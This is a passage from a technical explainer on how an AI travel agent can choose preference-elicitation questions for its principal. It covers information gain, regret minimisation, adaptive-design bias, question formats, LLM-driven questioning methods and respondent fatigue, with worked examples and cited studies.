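An even split isn't enough to make a question useful. If an agent offers two flights that differ only in their flight numbers, it can be sure that the principal will choose each with a probability of 50%, and it will learn nothing from the answer. Expected information gain avoids this problem by subtracting the uncertainty that comes from noise:

information gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

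Here p is the probability of a yes under one hypothesis about the partworths, and the averages weight each hypothesis by its probability. H is the entropy, which measures the uncertainty of an answer in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 for a toss-up and 0 for an answer that is certain. The first term is therefore the agent's total uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the partworths. The difference is the average reduction in uncertainty about the partworths.

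Suppose the agent considers it equally likely that an hour is worth $60 or $100. The price partworth is 1.0 per $100 in both cases.

| Question | Chance of yes if an hour is worth $60 | If it is worth $100 | Total uncertainty (bits) | Part due to noise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical flights with different numbers | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pay $80 to save one hour | 45% | 55% | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
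| Pay $400 to save five hours | 27% | 73% | 1 | 0.840 | 0.160 |
| Pay $80 to save five hours | 90% | 99% | 0.316 | 0.290 | 0.027 |

(For the identical flights, "yes" means choosing the first one.)

The agent expects a 50–50 split on each of the first three questions, so a rule based only on balance would rate them equally. But the five-hour question yields about 22 times as much information as the one-hour question. Even the last question, which the agent is 94% sure will get a yes, is more informative than asking about paying $80 for one hour.

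To become 95% sure of either value, the agent needs an average of about six questions if it keeps asking the five-hour question, and about 136 if it keeps asking the one-hour question. It reaches that confidence when the answers favouring one value outnumber those favouring the other by three with the five-hour question, or by 15 with the one-hour question.

When the agent's belief is normally distributed, a question's information gain is closely related to its effect on D-error. The gain in bits is roughly half the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the question multiplies the determinant of the agent's combined information. That factor is 1.01 for the one-hour question and 1.25 for the five-hour question, which again gives about 0.007 and 0.16 bits. An agent that chooses one question at a time should therefore often choose similar questions with either measure.

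### How far to stretch a question

In the logit model, raising the stakes further would yield even more information. Asking whether someone would pay $800 to save ten hours would yield 0.47 bits. Several things limit this in practice.

The formula assumes that five hours are worth five times as much as one. But a five-hour saving may spare the principal a night in an airport hotel, so someone who pays $400 for it might not pay $80 to save a single hour. The larger price might also exceed the budget for the trip, and then the agent would learn little about the value of an hour from a refusal. And few pairs of real flights differ by ten hours, so the agent would have to invent them.

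The answers may also become less reliable. If the principal's choices followed utility only half as closely in the five-hour question, its information gain would fall from 0.16 to 0.04 bits. If the noise grew in proportion to the stakes, the gain would be 0.007 bits, no better than for the one-hour question.

*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) includes such a limit in its model. The model describes each person by an ideal point, such as a favorite departure time, and assumes that people prefer options close to it. The further an option is from the ideal point, the noisier the person's judgment of it. Two options are hard to compare if they are almost the same or very different, so the most informative pair is somewhere in between.

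Their program designs this pair directly instead of scoring a long list of candidates. It centers the pair on its current estimate of the ideal point and separates the two options in the direction where that estimate is most uncertain. Then it searches for the best distance between them. For example, if the agent estimates that the principal's favorite departure time is around 10 a.m., it might offer flights at 8 a.m. and noon.

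If the agent can show only flights that exist, replacing each invented flight with the nearest real one may produce a poor pair. Nadagouda and colleagues therefore look for real pairs whose midpoint and separation are close to those of the ideal pair, then calculate the exact information gain for the best matches. On a dataset of preferences between text summaries, this worked about as well as scoring every pair and took much less time. When they used invented pairs to tune a simulated robot's controller, their method did best in every experiment. These tests show that the search works, but not how quickly people's answers become unreliable as the options move further apart.

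A sensible compromise for a travel agent is to ask about the largest trade-off that still resembles the principal's real bookings. If the principal mostly takes short flights, the trade-off might be two hours for $160, which yields 0.03 bits of information.

### Choosing questions for the next decision

Like D-error, information gain counts knowledge that won't affect any booking. An alternative is to choose the question that most reduces regret, which is how much worse the agent's choice is for the principal than the best available option.

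Suppose the agent's next decision is again about the flight that saves two hours for $160, where a wrong choice costs the principal $40. The agent also doesn't know whether the principal loves or hates overnight flights (in the table, the partworth for an overnight flight is equally likely to be +2 or −2), but both flights on offer leave in the morning.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Reduction in expected regret |
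|---|---|---|
| Pay $80 to save one hour | 0.007 | $2 |
| Pay $400 to save five hours | 0.16 | $9 |
| Overnight or daytime flight | 0.47 | $0 |

An agent that maximizes information asks about overnight flights, although the answer can't change the booking, while one that minimizes regret asks the five-hour question. Bits are also a poor guide to how much better one question is than another. In the table, the five-hour question gives 22 times as much information as the one-hour question but reduces regret less than five times as much.

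But the agent may need to look beyond the next booking. If overnight flights come up often, it can add up the expected regret over the bookings it is likely to make before it next asks.

In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) minimize worst-case regret instead of average regret. They wanted to help a homelessness agency in Los Angeles choose a policy for allocating scarce housing, where a bad recommendation could do great harm. Their method assumes that each question will get the least helpful answer, and that the true preferences will be the ones that make the recommendation worst, instead of assigning probabilities to the possible preferences.

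In the flight decision, suppose the agent knows only that an hour is worth between $60 and $100 to the principal, and answers contain no errors. Asking whether the principal would pay $80 an hour is better than asking about $70, because either answer to the $80 question settles whether to pay $160 to save two hours. If the agent asks about $70 and hears yes, the value could still be anywhere from $70 to $100, so booking the faster flight could leave the principal up to $20 worse off.

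In tests on simulated data, Vayanos and colleagues' method of choosing questions led to better worst-case recommendations than earlier methods did. It also allows for limited errors in the answers. For routine travel, though, expected regret is probably the better measure, because a bad booking is rarely a disaster and guarding against unlikely preferences could use up questions that would help more often.

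### Looking more than one question ahead

An agent that looks only one question ahead can miss the value of a series of questions, just as it can when deciding whether to ask at all. For example, if the principal agrees to pay $400 for five hours, the agent becomes 73% sure that an hour is worth $100, and one more equally reliable answer can't improve its booking.

But if the agent asks two more questions, it can follow the majority of the three answers. This lowers its chance of a wrong booking from 27% to 18%, which is worth about $3.60 in total. Information gain is less prone to the problem, because the second question still has an information gain of 0.13 bits. An agent could use information gain to choose among relevant questions when no single question reduces regret.

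Planning a complete series of questions is usually too slow. With 200 candidate questions and two possible answers to each, an agent has to consider 80,000 combinations to plan two questions ahead, 32 million to plan three, and about 5 trillion to plan five. Sauré and Vielma set up the full planning problem but choose only the best next question. Vayanos and colleagues plan several questions as a fixed batch and revise the plan as answers arrive. A travel agent could do something similar by comparing a few short series, such as asking about time twice or asking about time and then price.

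### When adaptive questions bias the estimates

Choosing questions based on earlier answers can also distort the partworths. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, studied popular survey software that shows people pairs of options and asks how strongly they prefer one to the other. The software chooses each pair so that the two options have nearly equal estimated utility.

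Suppose, for example, that a window seat is worth $30 to the principal and lounge access is worth $20. The agent first asks how much more the seat is worth than the lounge. The right answer is $10, but the principal's answer is equally likely to be $20 too high or $20 too low. The agent then asks for the value of whichever perk looks less valuable, because that question seems more balanced. For simplicity, the second answer is always right.

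| First answer | Second question | Estimate for the seat | Estimate for the lounge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seat is worth $30 more | Lounge: $20 | $50 | $20 |
| The seat is worth $10 less | Seat: $30 | $30 | $40 |
| Average | | $40 | $30 |

Both averages are $10 too high. Neither answer is biased by itself, but the error in the first determines which perk the agent asks about next, and so which estimate the error affects. The relative error is larger for the smaller partworth, at 50% compared with 33% for the larger one. Hauser and Toubia prove that, under their assumptions, the same pattern holds for any two features. They compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the prize. Similarly, the pair that looks most balanced probably looks that way partly because of errors.

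In the simulations, the bias disappeared when the software asked the same questions but drew new random errors for the answers. Otherwise, it grew over roughly the first 20 questions, so asking a few more wouldn't have solved the problem.

They also reanalyzed a survey about laptop bags. The average partworth was 42% larger among the 80 people who got adaptive questions than among the 88 who got fixed ones. The estimated value of a handle was about $28 in the adaptive survey and about $16 in the fixed one, so a company that had to charge $20 for the handle would have included it based on the first survey but not the second. But the two surveys went to different people and may have differed in other ways too. In their simulations, the bias was about 12–18%, roughly the size of ordinary response error.

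These results concern ratings. Hauser and Toubia tested polyhedral choice questions and found no significant bias of this kind compared with an orthogonal design.

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, argue that the bias needn't affect the conclusions even when it exists. Their argument rests on the likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihood contains everything the data reveal about the partworths. For two questions, Bayes' rule gives

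posterior ∝ prior × P(answer 1 | question 1, partworths) × P(answer 2 | question 2, partworths)

A complete calculation would also include the probability that the agent chose question 2, but this probability cancels out of the posterior. The choice depends only on the first question and answer, which the agent has recorded, so its probability is the same for all partworths.

The two papers judge estimates by different standards. Hauser and Toubia ask what the estimates would average if the same person answered many times, while Liu and colleagues ask what to believe after one set of answers. In the example, an agent told that the seat is worth $30 more than the lounge shouldn't just accept $50 for the seat. If its prior says that seats are rarely worth so much, it will attribute part of the answer to error. When the prior and the noise model are right, its estimates will be correct on average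 among principals who give the same answers. If the prior is wrong, this is no longer guaranteed, but the same is true with fixed questions.

The argument also requires the agent to use all the information that influenced its questions. *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* (Danaf, Guevara and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument from ratings to choices and shows when it fails. If the first questions don't depend on the person's unrecorded preferences and the analysis includes every later answer, the estimates are consistent, meaning they approach the true values as data accumulate. If the analysis leaves out some answers, the estimates can be inconsistent.

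Suppose half of a company's users value a seat at $30 and a lounge at $20, and the other half value the seat at $20 and the lounge at $30. Each user's agent first finds out which perk the user values less, then asks how much that perk is worth to them. If the company analyzes only the second answers, it will estimate each perk's average value at $20 instead of the true $25, because only the users who prefer the other perk gave a value for it.

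An agent can easily make this mistake during re-elicitation, because it often builds its questions from earlier bookings. Danaf and colleagues describe work by Train and Wilson on surveys that start from a traveler's real choice and then vary it. Estimates from the survey answers alone were inconsistent, but properly combining the answers with the real choices solved the problem. An agent that designs questions from old bookings should therefore keep those bookings in its prior, with extra variance for drift, instead of estimating partworths from the new answers alone.

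If the agent chooses its first question using information from outside the preference model, such as an email showing that the principal is in a hurry, its prior should include that information too. The agent should also keep any answer that later looks careless, because that answer helped determine the questions that followed. It can allow for carelessness in the noise model instead. In simulations by Danaf and colleagues, the bias from a poor start shrank as each person made more choices, but an agent with only five answers can't rely on that.

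## Choices, rankings, instructions or conversation: the form of the question

So far the agent has mostly asked the principal to choose between two flights. It could also show several flights, ask for a ranking, a rating or a written instruction, or ask what has changed. These forms differ in how much the agent can learn from one answer, how much effort the answer takes the principal, and how easily the agent can turn it into partworths.

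### What one answer can reveal

A choice between two options has two possible answers, so it conveys at most one bit of information. A choice among four conveys up to two bits, and a rating on a seven-point scale up to 2.8. Best–worst scaling asks for both the best and the worst option in a set. With four flights, there are 12 possible answers, so the limit is 3.6 bits, and the two picks show which flight is preferred in five of the six possible pairs.

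Because real answers are noisy, they provide far less information than these limits allow, and extra options help only if they test a preference the agent is trying to learn. The table gives the information gain (the average reduction in uncertainty) for several questions. In the first four rows, the agent is unsure only whether an hour is worth $60 or $100. In the last three, it is also unsure whether a lie-flat seat is worth $300 or $500.

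| In doubt | Question | Picks | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | Slow flight, or one that saves five hours for $400 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Hour | Those two, or one that saves 2.5 hours for $200 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Hour | Best and worst of those three | 2 | 0.18 |
| Hour | The first question, asked twice | 2 | 0.29 |
| Hour and seat | Slow flight, five hours faster for $400, or slow with a lie-flat seat for $400 | 1 | 0.26 |
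| Hour and seat | Best and worst of those three | 2 | 0.42 |
| Hour and seat | Two separate questions with two flights each | 2 | 0.32 |

When only one trade-off is in doubt, adding a compromise flight makes the question worse. The principal picks the compromise 31% of the time whether an hour is worth $60 or $100, so that choice doesn't help distinguish the two values. When two trade-offs are in doubt, the third flight tests the second trade-off. Asking for the best and worst flights then reveals more than two separate questions would, because it also compares the faster flight with the more comfortable one. All this assumes that the principal compares three flights as carefully as two, and picks the worst as carefully as the best.

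In another version of best–worst scaling, people see a list of attributes, such as price, travel time and seat, and pick the one that matters most to them and the one that matters least. This is quick, but someone who picks travel time as most important could value an hour at $60 or at $100. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, asked people to rank the features of news articles by importance. Those rankings predicted people's choices between articles less well than weights learned from their answers to choice questions.

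Someone can use a rating to show how strongly they like a flight, but the agent has to learn how that person uses the scale, and a one-point difference may just be noise. A low rating after a trip can alert the agent to a problem, but doesn't show which attribute caused it.

Question forms also differ in how much effort they take to answer. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) gave 388 people five minutes to convey their preferences in one of six ways. People generally found judging examples or answering yes-or-no questions less demanding than writing a description of what they wanted.

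### Holding some attributes constant

The agent can make a choice question easier by varying only the attributes it is unsure about. Survey researchers call the options in such a question partial profiles. *A comparison of partial profile designs for discrete choice experiments* (Kessels, Jones and Goos, 2012) traces the idea to a 1974 paper by Paul Green. If the agent is unsure how much the user values time, it can offer two flights with the same airline, seat and departure time that differ only in price and duration.

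Partial profiles also prevent one attribute from deciding every answer. A principal who never takes overnight flights will choose a daytime flight over an overnight one whatever the prices and durations, so the agent will learn nothing about how much the principal would pay to save an hour. If both flights are in the daytime, the principal has to weigh price against duration.

The drawback is that a question provides no information about the attributes it holds constant. Kessels and colleagues measured this for surveys of 15 questions with six attributes. Holding two attributes constant in each question, and treating all six equally, reduced efficiency by about 20%, so a survey would need 27% more respondents for the same precision. The loss was about half as large when the attributes held constant were mostly those with few levels. These figures assume that people weigh all six attributes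 when all six vary. If they don't, partial profiles may not reduce efficiency at all.

Researchers disagree about how often choice questions overwhelm people. Some studies found that more attributes led to more errors, while the choice researcher Jordan Louviere has argued that people cope with complex choices every day. Kessels and colleagues give the example of shoppers in the cereal aisle.

An agent that suspects that only a few partworths have changed has less to lose, because it doesn't need equal precision about the rest. The makers of JMP, a statistics program, did something close to re-elicitation when they surveyed users about the look of its graphs and reports, varying three of seven attributes in each question. The answers from 239 people suggested that users preferred a white report background to a bluish one, but the effect wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09).

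Kessels and colleagues then designed a follow-up survey. They dropped two attributes that had shown no significant effect and used the first survey's estimates, with their uncertainty, as the prior. In the design they recommended, the background color varied in every question. They would advise against this in a first survey, because an attribute that always varies might dominate the answers, but by the follow-up they already knew that background color didn't.

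An agent can use its old partworths in the same way, but it should hold different attributes constant in different questions. For example, it still needs one question that trades price against something other than time. The agent should also say which attributes are constant. Otherwise the principal may assume the cheaper flight is with a worse airline, and the answer will reflect that assumption as well as the price.

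### Choices against written instructions

The principal could write down what they want instead of answering questions, but they may leave out a preference that matters. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveler who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveler wanted to avoid but never mentioned.

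Their experiment compared instructions with choices. Each of 267 American adults made 13 choices between two lotteries. They then wrote a prompt instructing an AI agent how to choose for them, and could look back at their earlier choices as they wrote. Finally, they made 13 new, similar choices. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict these new choices, one from the person's first 13 choices and the other from the prompt. People had a reason to write carefully because their bonus could depend on a lottery one of the agents picked for them.

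| What the agent knew about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The advantage of choices over prompts was small but statistically significant, and it appeared in both easy and hard questions. A standard economic model fitted to the same 13 choices predicted 75% of the new ones, so the language model used the data about as well as a conventional method.

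Two choices improved the agent's predictions as much as the prompt did, provided they came from the harder questions. In the easy questions, one lottery was plainly better, so the answer revealed little about the person. Matching the prompt doesn't mean that two choices reveal someone's tastes in full, because the agent already predicted 65% of choices from general knowledge and the prompt raised this by only six points.

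People's own prompts were weak mostly because such prompts are hard to write. Claude's prompts predicted choices about as well as the choices themselves did, so text can carry the necessary information. Claude's prompts were also much longer, averaging 1,546 characters compared with 239 for people's. However, when Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, its prompts did no better than people's own.

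Choices worked better for 46% of people, prompts for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. The difference was related to a well-known inconsistency in how people treat risk. Many people prefer a certain sum to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger sum to a 25% chance of the smaller. Standard theory predicts no such reversal, because both chances have been divided by four. Among people who never made such reversals, choices and prompts did about equally well. Each reversal lowered the prompt-based agent's accuracy by 4.1 percentage points and the choice-based agent's by 2.6, perhaps because these people's preferences are harder to put into words.

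People couldn't reliably tell which method worked better for them. When Ellis and Huang asked them to pick one of the two agents to decide for them, 56% picked the more accurate one (excluding ties), which is not significantly better than chance. A travel agent therefore shouldn't rely on the principal's opinion of which form of question works better. It can check which form better predicts whether the principal accepts or swaps the next few bookings.

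Ellis and Huang gave some agents both the choices and the prompt. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49%. A new instruction that a principal writes because their preferences have changed will often conflict with their old choices. If the agent simply gives a language model both, the outcome will depend partly on which model it uses. Explicitly reducing the weight of the old choices, as described earlier, is safer.

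Lotteries are a clean test because a few amounts and probabilities describe each option completely and the choices have real payoffs. But testing with lotteries may also favor choices over prompts, since most people have little practice describing their attitude to risk. A travel rule such as "Never book me on an overnight flight" is easy to write, and 13 choices might not reveal it if few of them involved overnight flights. However, flights have more attributes than lotteries, so a complete description of the principal's trade-offs would be harder to write.

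The experiment also took less than half an hour on average, and some later questions repeated earlier ones with higher stakes, so it can't show whether choices or instructions go out of date faster. For a travel agent, the results support using choices to measure trade-offs such as time against money, but they provide much less evidence about firm rules.

### Letting a language model write the questions

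A language model can turn any of these forms into a conversation. In 2023, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 ask people about the articles they liked to read, when stealing bread is acceptable, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 then predicted their judgments of new cases. Its yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than people's own written descriptions in all three areas, although the difference for the moral questions wasn't statistically significant. Some descriptions were wrong. For example, one person wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu.

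These early systems let the language model choose the questions, and its choices were often poor. In *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (2024), GPT-3.5 identified a topic the user liked, kept generating questions about it, and then repeated the same question. Some GPT-4 users in the study by Handa and colleagues complained of the same problem.

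Handa and colleagues therefore divided the work in their system, OPEN, between GPT-4 and a Bayesian program. GPT-4 listed ten features that might matter to someone choosing news articles. The Bayesian program tracked the weight of each feature and selected the comparison with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 then turned that comparison into an ordinary question with example articles. In tests with about 40 people per version, OPEN predicted choices between real articles better than a version in which GPT-4 chose the comparisons itself. Predictions were also significantly worse when people saw the comparisons as raw lists of features.

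This arrangement would suit an agent that already has partworths for price, time and seats. Its main limitation is that the ten features were fixed from the start, so OPEN couldn't learn about any others.

### Choosing questions by simulating the answers

Newer methods don't need a fixed list of features. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use the language model's own guesses as the hypotheses. For each question, their method goes through five steps:

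1. The model lists possible answers to the overall problem, such as animals in a guessing game or descriptions of a person's taste in films.
2. It checks each hypothesis against all the earlier answers and discards any that makes one of them too unlikely. The remaining hypotheses get equal weight.
3. It writes several candidate questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers.
4. It estimates how likely each answer would be if each hypothesis were true, and uses these simulated answers to calculate the expected information gain.
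5. It asks the question with the highest gain, records the answer and starts again.

In one illustration, the model has to identify a famous man born in the 20th century. Asking whether he is European has a gain of 0.80 bits. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal has a gain of only 0.01 bits, because the answer would be hard to predict even given his identity.

Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on the game 20 Questions, using 100 hidden targets in each of three categories. A language model answered the questions. The table shows how often GPT-4o identified the target.

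| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the next question directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Reason first, then write it | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Split the hypotheses as evenly as possible | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| BED-LLM without filtering | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| BED-LLM, but the model judges which question is best | 70% | 50% | 42% |

Across six models, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37 percentage points compared with having the models write questions directly. Filtering was essential because the models often suggested candidates that contradicted earlier answers. For example, GPT-4o-mini still suggested Rosa Parks and Angela Davis after an answer had established that the target was male.

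The same filter removes every hypothesis that conflicts with an earlier answer. In re-elicitation, some of those answers may predate a change in the principal's preferences, and the filter may then remove the correct description of what they want now. An agent that uses this method should apply the filter only to answers given since the suspected change, or apply it much less strictly to older ones.

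Choudhury and colleagues also tested BED-LLM on film preferences. They created 200 simulated users from real people's film ratings, and the model asked each one five multiple-choice questions before recommending ten films. The simulated users rated BED-LLM's recommendations higher than those based on directly written questions, though directly written questions did relatively better here than in the guessing game. BED-LLM's advantage was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model, which is closer to questioning a real person. Because no people answered the questions, the test doesn't show how well the method handles people's inconsistent answers.

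The calculations also make BED-LLM slower. With one large model, playing all 100 animal games took about two and a half hours, compared with 26 minutes when the model wrote questions directly.

### Training the model to ask better questions

*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) moves the calculation into training, so the model doesn't have to repeat it in every conversation. During training, the model writes eight alternative questions from the same point in a game of 20 Questions. Each question earns a reward for its expected information gain and a bonus if the model guesses the target within three turns, minus a small penalty for every turn without a correct guess. Training then makes the model more likely to ask questions that scored above average.

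Two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, were trained on 1,000 targets from 20 categories and tested on animals and plants, two categories not used in training. The smaller model's success rate more than doubled, but the larger model's rose by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The trained models beat BED-LLM on animals at both sizes and were 25 to 36 times faster.

In these tests, BED-LLM made the larger model worse at identifying animals, although Choudhury and colleagues had found that it never reduced a model's success rate. Hartmann and colleagues used a reimplementation of the method and different models, which may explain why the results differ.

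Whether the skill carries over to other tasks is less clear. On a medical benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient, training raised the smaller model's accuracy from 46.7% to 47.6% and left the larger one's almost unchanged. Hartmann and colleagues didn't test preferences. They describe another 2026 method that rewards questions for raising the model's confidence in the right answer. That method also improved performance on customer service and personalization tasks.

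A travel agent that only has to choose between price–time trade-offs can use explicit partworths to calculate a question's information gain directly in a fraction of a second, and use the language model only to word the question. It doesn't need simulated answers or special training, which are more useful when the agent can't describe the principal's preferences with a short list of attributes.

### Which form suits which situation

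| Situation | Suitable form |
|---|---|
| One trade-off is in doubt | Choice between two flights that differ only in those attributes |
| Several partworths are in doubt | Best and worst of three or four flights |
| The principal has a firm rule or a one-time exception | Written instruction |
| The agent wants a quick check after a trip | Rating |
| The model can't explain the corrections | Open question, followed by choices |

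The last case is the easiest to miss, because a choice question can measure only the attributes the agent includes. Suppose the principal still values an hour at $60 but recently missed a connection and would now pay $80 more for a direct flight. The agent's model has no attribute for connections, and all the faster flights it offers happen to be direct.

A direct flight that saves two hours is then worth $200 to the principal: $120 for the time and $80 for avoiding the connection. An agent that attributes all of this to time will value an hour at $100. The next time it compares two direct flights, it will pay up to $200 to save two hours, although the principal would pay only $120. More questions of the same kind will make the agent more confident in the wrong explanation.

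By varying the number of hours saved, the agent can look for signs that something other than time is affecting the principal's choices. A direct flight that saves five hours is worth $380, or $76 an hour, while one that saves a single hour is worth $140. If the apparent value of an hour keeps falling as the time saved increases, another factor may be affecting the choices. Another sign is that the principal keeps swapping flights for direct ones but gives answers that imply $60 an hour when both flights in a question are direct.

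The agent can then ask, "What made you change your last two flights?" The principal may mention the missed connection. In the study by Li and colleagues, people reported that the model's questions raised considerations they hadn't anticipated. A conversation may therefore also help a principal who isn't sure of the reason. If typing is inconvenient, the agent can list likely reasons, such as travel time, the airline and the connection, and add "something else".

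An open answer shows which attribute matters to the user but rarely how much. "I don't want to miss another connection" could come from someone who would pay $20 to avoid one or someone who would pay $200. The agent should therefore add connections to its model with a wide prior on their weight, then ask the user to choose between two flights of equal length, one with a connection and one direct but $80 more expensive.

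## How many questions people will answer well

A principal who answers five questions in a row may give the last one less thought than the first. Survey researchers call this fatigue, a term that covers four different changes: people may answer more randomly, follow a simple rule such as taking the cheapest flight, pick whichever option comes first, or stop answering. Satisficing means taking shortcuts instead of weighing the options.

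The table shows how these habits affect the answers of a principal who values an hour at $100. Each question offers a slow flight and one that saves five hours.

| How the principal answers | Takes the faster flight at $400 extra | At $600 extra | An hour seems to be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs price against time | 73% | 27% | $100 |
| Does the same, but with half the scale | 62% | 38% | $100 |
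| Looks only at price | 2% | under 1% | $0 |
| Picks the first flight 30% of the time, with the slow one first | 51% | 19% | $81 |
| Picks the first flight 30% of the time, with the fast one first | 81% | 49% | $119 |

Random answers make the agent less certain but don't change the trade-off it estimates. Looking only at price is more harmful, because the answers become more consistent and the agent may conclude that the principal no longer cares about time. The agent can check for this by offering to save five hours for $10. A principal who weighs both attributes would accept 99% of the time, and one who looks only at price would accept no more than half the time. If the principal refuses but keeps swapping slow flights for fast ones, the answers are probably wrong. Alternating the order of the flights solves the problem in the last two rows, because the errors cancel out and leave only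 extra noise.

When people quit, the rest of their answers are missing. In a survey, if the most patient people are the ones who stay, the late answers can also look better than they would have if everyone had finished.

Learning can hide fatigue, because scale may rise as people get used to the questions and then fall as they tire, leaving the first and last answers equally reliable. If the hardest questions always come last, people will seem to tire even if they don't, so researchers shuffle the order.

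### What happens over many questions

The worry about long choice surveys comes largely from a 1994 study by Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly, in which scale fell significantly over as many as 16 choices. *Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012) revisited the question with more data, from five transport surveys in the United States, Britain, Denmark and Australia. About 7,200 people answered between 8 and 16 questions each, in shuffled order. Scale didn't steadily decline in any of the surveys, and in some it rose. Letting scale vary from question to question made almost no difference to estimates such as the value of travel time.

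The clearest problem was in the first question, where Danish travelers who weren't commuting chose the left-hand option so often that travel time had no significant effect on their answers. This habit weakened quickly, so an agent that asks only one question could get a worse answer than one that asks several.

*Beyond the breaking point?* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019) studied how many attributes people can handle. A companion experiment by the same researchers studied how many choices people can make. In it, 4,921 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each made 30 choices between two imaginary presidential candidates. The table shows how much a candidate's party and education affected the workers' choices.

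| Question | Effect of party (percentage points) | Effect of education | Variation in choices explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26.3 | 18.6 | 10.4% |
| Second | 23.8 | 15.2 | 7.9% |
| Thirtieth | 23.3 | 14.0 | 7.5% |

Most of the decline came immediately after the first question. The pattern was similar among 1,613 people from another survey panel.

Health researchers have found somewhat more fatigue. Bech, Kjaer and Lauridsen (2011), in *Does the number of choice sets matter?*, gave 1,053 people 5, 9 or 17 questions about dental services. Response rates were the same in all three groups, and people reported similar certainty about their answers. But answers were somewhat noisier with 17 questions than with 5, and some estimates of what people would pay differed. The pilot for *Public preferences regarding data linkage for research*, a study of health data in Scotland and Sweden,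 found that 12 questions tired people, so the researchers cut the number to six. By contrast, *How much is too much?* (2007) found that the number of questions had no significant effect on what Swedish households would pay to avoid power cuts.

The primer *Discrete choice experiments* cites some evidence that answers get noisier and more people drop out as surveys approach 20 questions. It also notes that the first few answers may be noisier and that a practice round could help. Most researchers ask fewer than 20 questions. In 13 of the 18 studies covered by *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment*, each person answered 10 to 14.

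Some of the disagreement comes from the statistical models. In *Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited*, Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014) show that the size of apparent learning and fatigue effects depends on whether the model allows people to differ in their preferences and consistency. In a 2012 version of the paper, which used a survey about Polish forests, they report that allowing for these differences matters more when the analysis includes too few questions per person. A model that gives everyone the same partworths treats real differences in taste as noise.

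The same thing happened with the toll-road survey from Atlanta that Hess and colleagues reanalyzed. A simple logit model showed significant changes in scale in two of the three samples. A model that let people differ in how much they cared about time and money showed significant changes only in the third. An agent with one principal could make a similar mistake by mixing questions about work trips and holidays. If its model has only one value for an hour of the principal's time, answers that differ because the context changed will look careless.

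### Do these results apply to a busy principal?

Several things may explain why people seemed to tire less than researchers expected. The questions had the same layout throughout, so people could get faster without becoming careless. Averages can also hide opposite changes, with some people learning while others give up. And someone who skims from the start won't show any decline.

The effects of age, military service, policy positions and other attributes persisted over the 30 questions, as did the effect of the candidates' party. This suggests that party's effect didn't stay strong merely because people simplified by concentrating on it.

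The participants were also used to surveys and had agreed to take one. The Mechanical Turk workers received $1.25, and very few quit. A principal who opens a travel app to book a flight hasn't set aside time for questions and loses nothing by ignoring them. The panel studies are therefore better evidence of how carefully people answer than of whether they will answer.

Experience with surveys may matter too. When Bansak and colleagues repeated their candidate study on a panel whose members take fewer surveys, the main attributes explained less of people's choices from the start, and their influence fell slightly more as the researchers added attributes. But a principal has a better reason to answer carefully than a panel member, because the answers affect the principal's flights. The principal may give five good answers and then ignore the sixth question instead of answering it at random.

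### When a more informative question is too hard

The logit model already allows for less consistent choices when options are close, but hard questions can also lower the scale itself.

Hess and colleagues saw signs of this in a British rail survey. People answered most consistently when they traded time against money, less so when they traded money against safety, and least when they traded time against safety. The researchers also found some evidence that the gap widened later in the survey, so people may tire sooner of difficult trade-offs.

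Adding attributes also makes questions harder. To measure this, Bansak and colleagues kept four main attributes and varied how many others they added. In a study of imaginary Senate candidates, the added attributes were mostly irrelevant details, such as a famous relative. Among Mechanical Turk workers, sharing a candidate's party raised the chance of choosing that candidate by 19.8 percentage points with no added attributes, and by at least 14.7 points with up to 35 added.

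In a second study, 3,307 people chose between hotel rooms, and the added attributes were ones guests might care about, such as pillow material. The effect of an ocean view fell from 17.5 points with no added attributes to 14.1 with six and 8.2 with 18. The effects of the other attributes that mattered shrank by similar proportions, so their relative importance stayed about the same.

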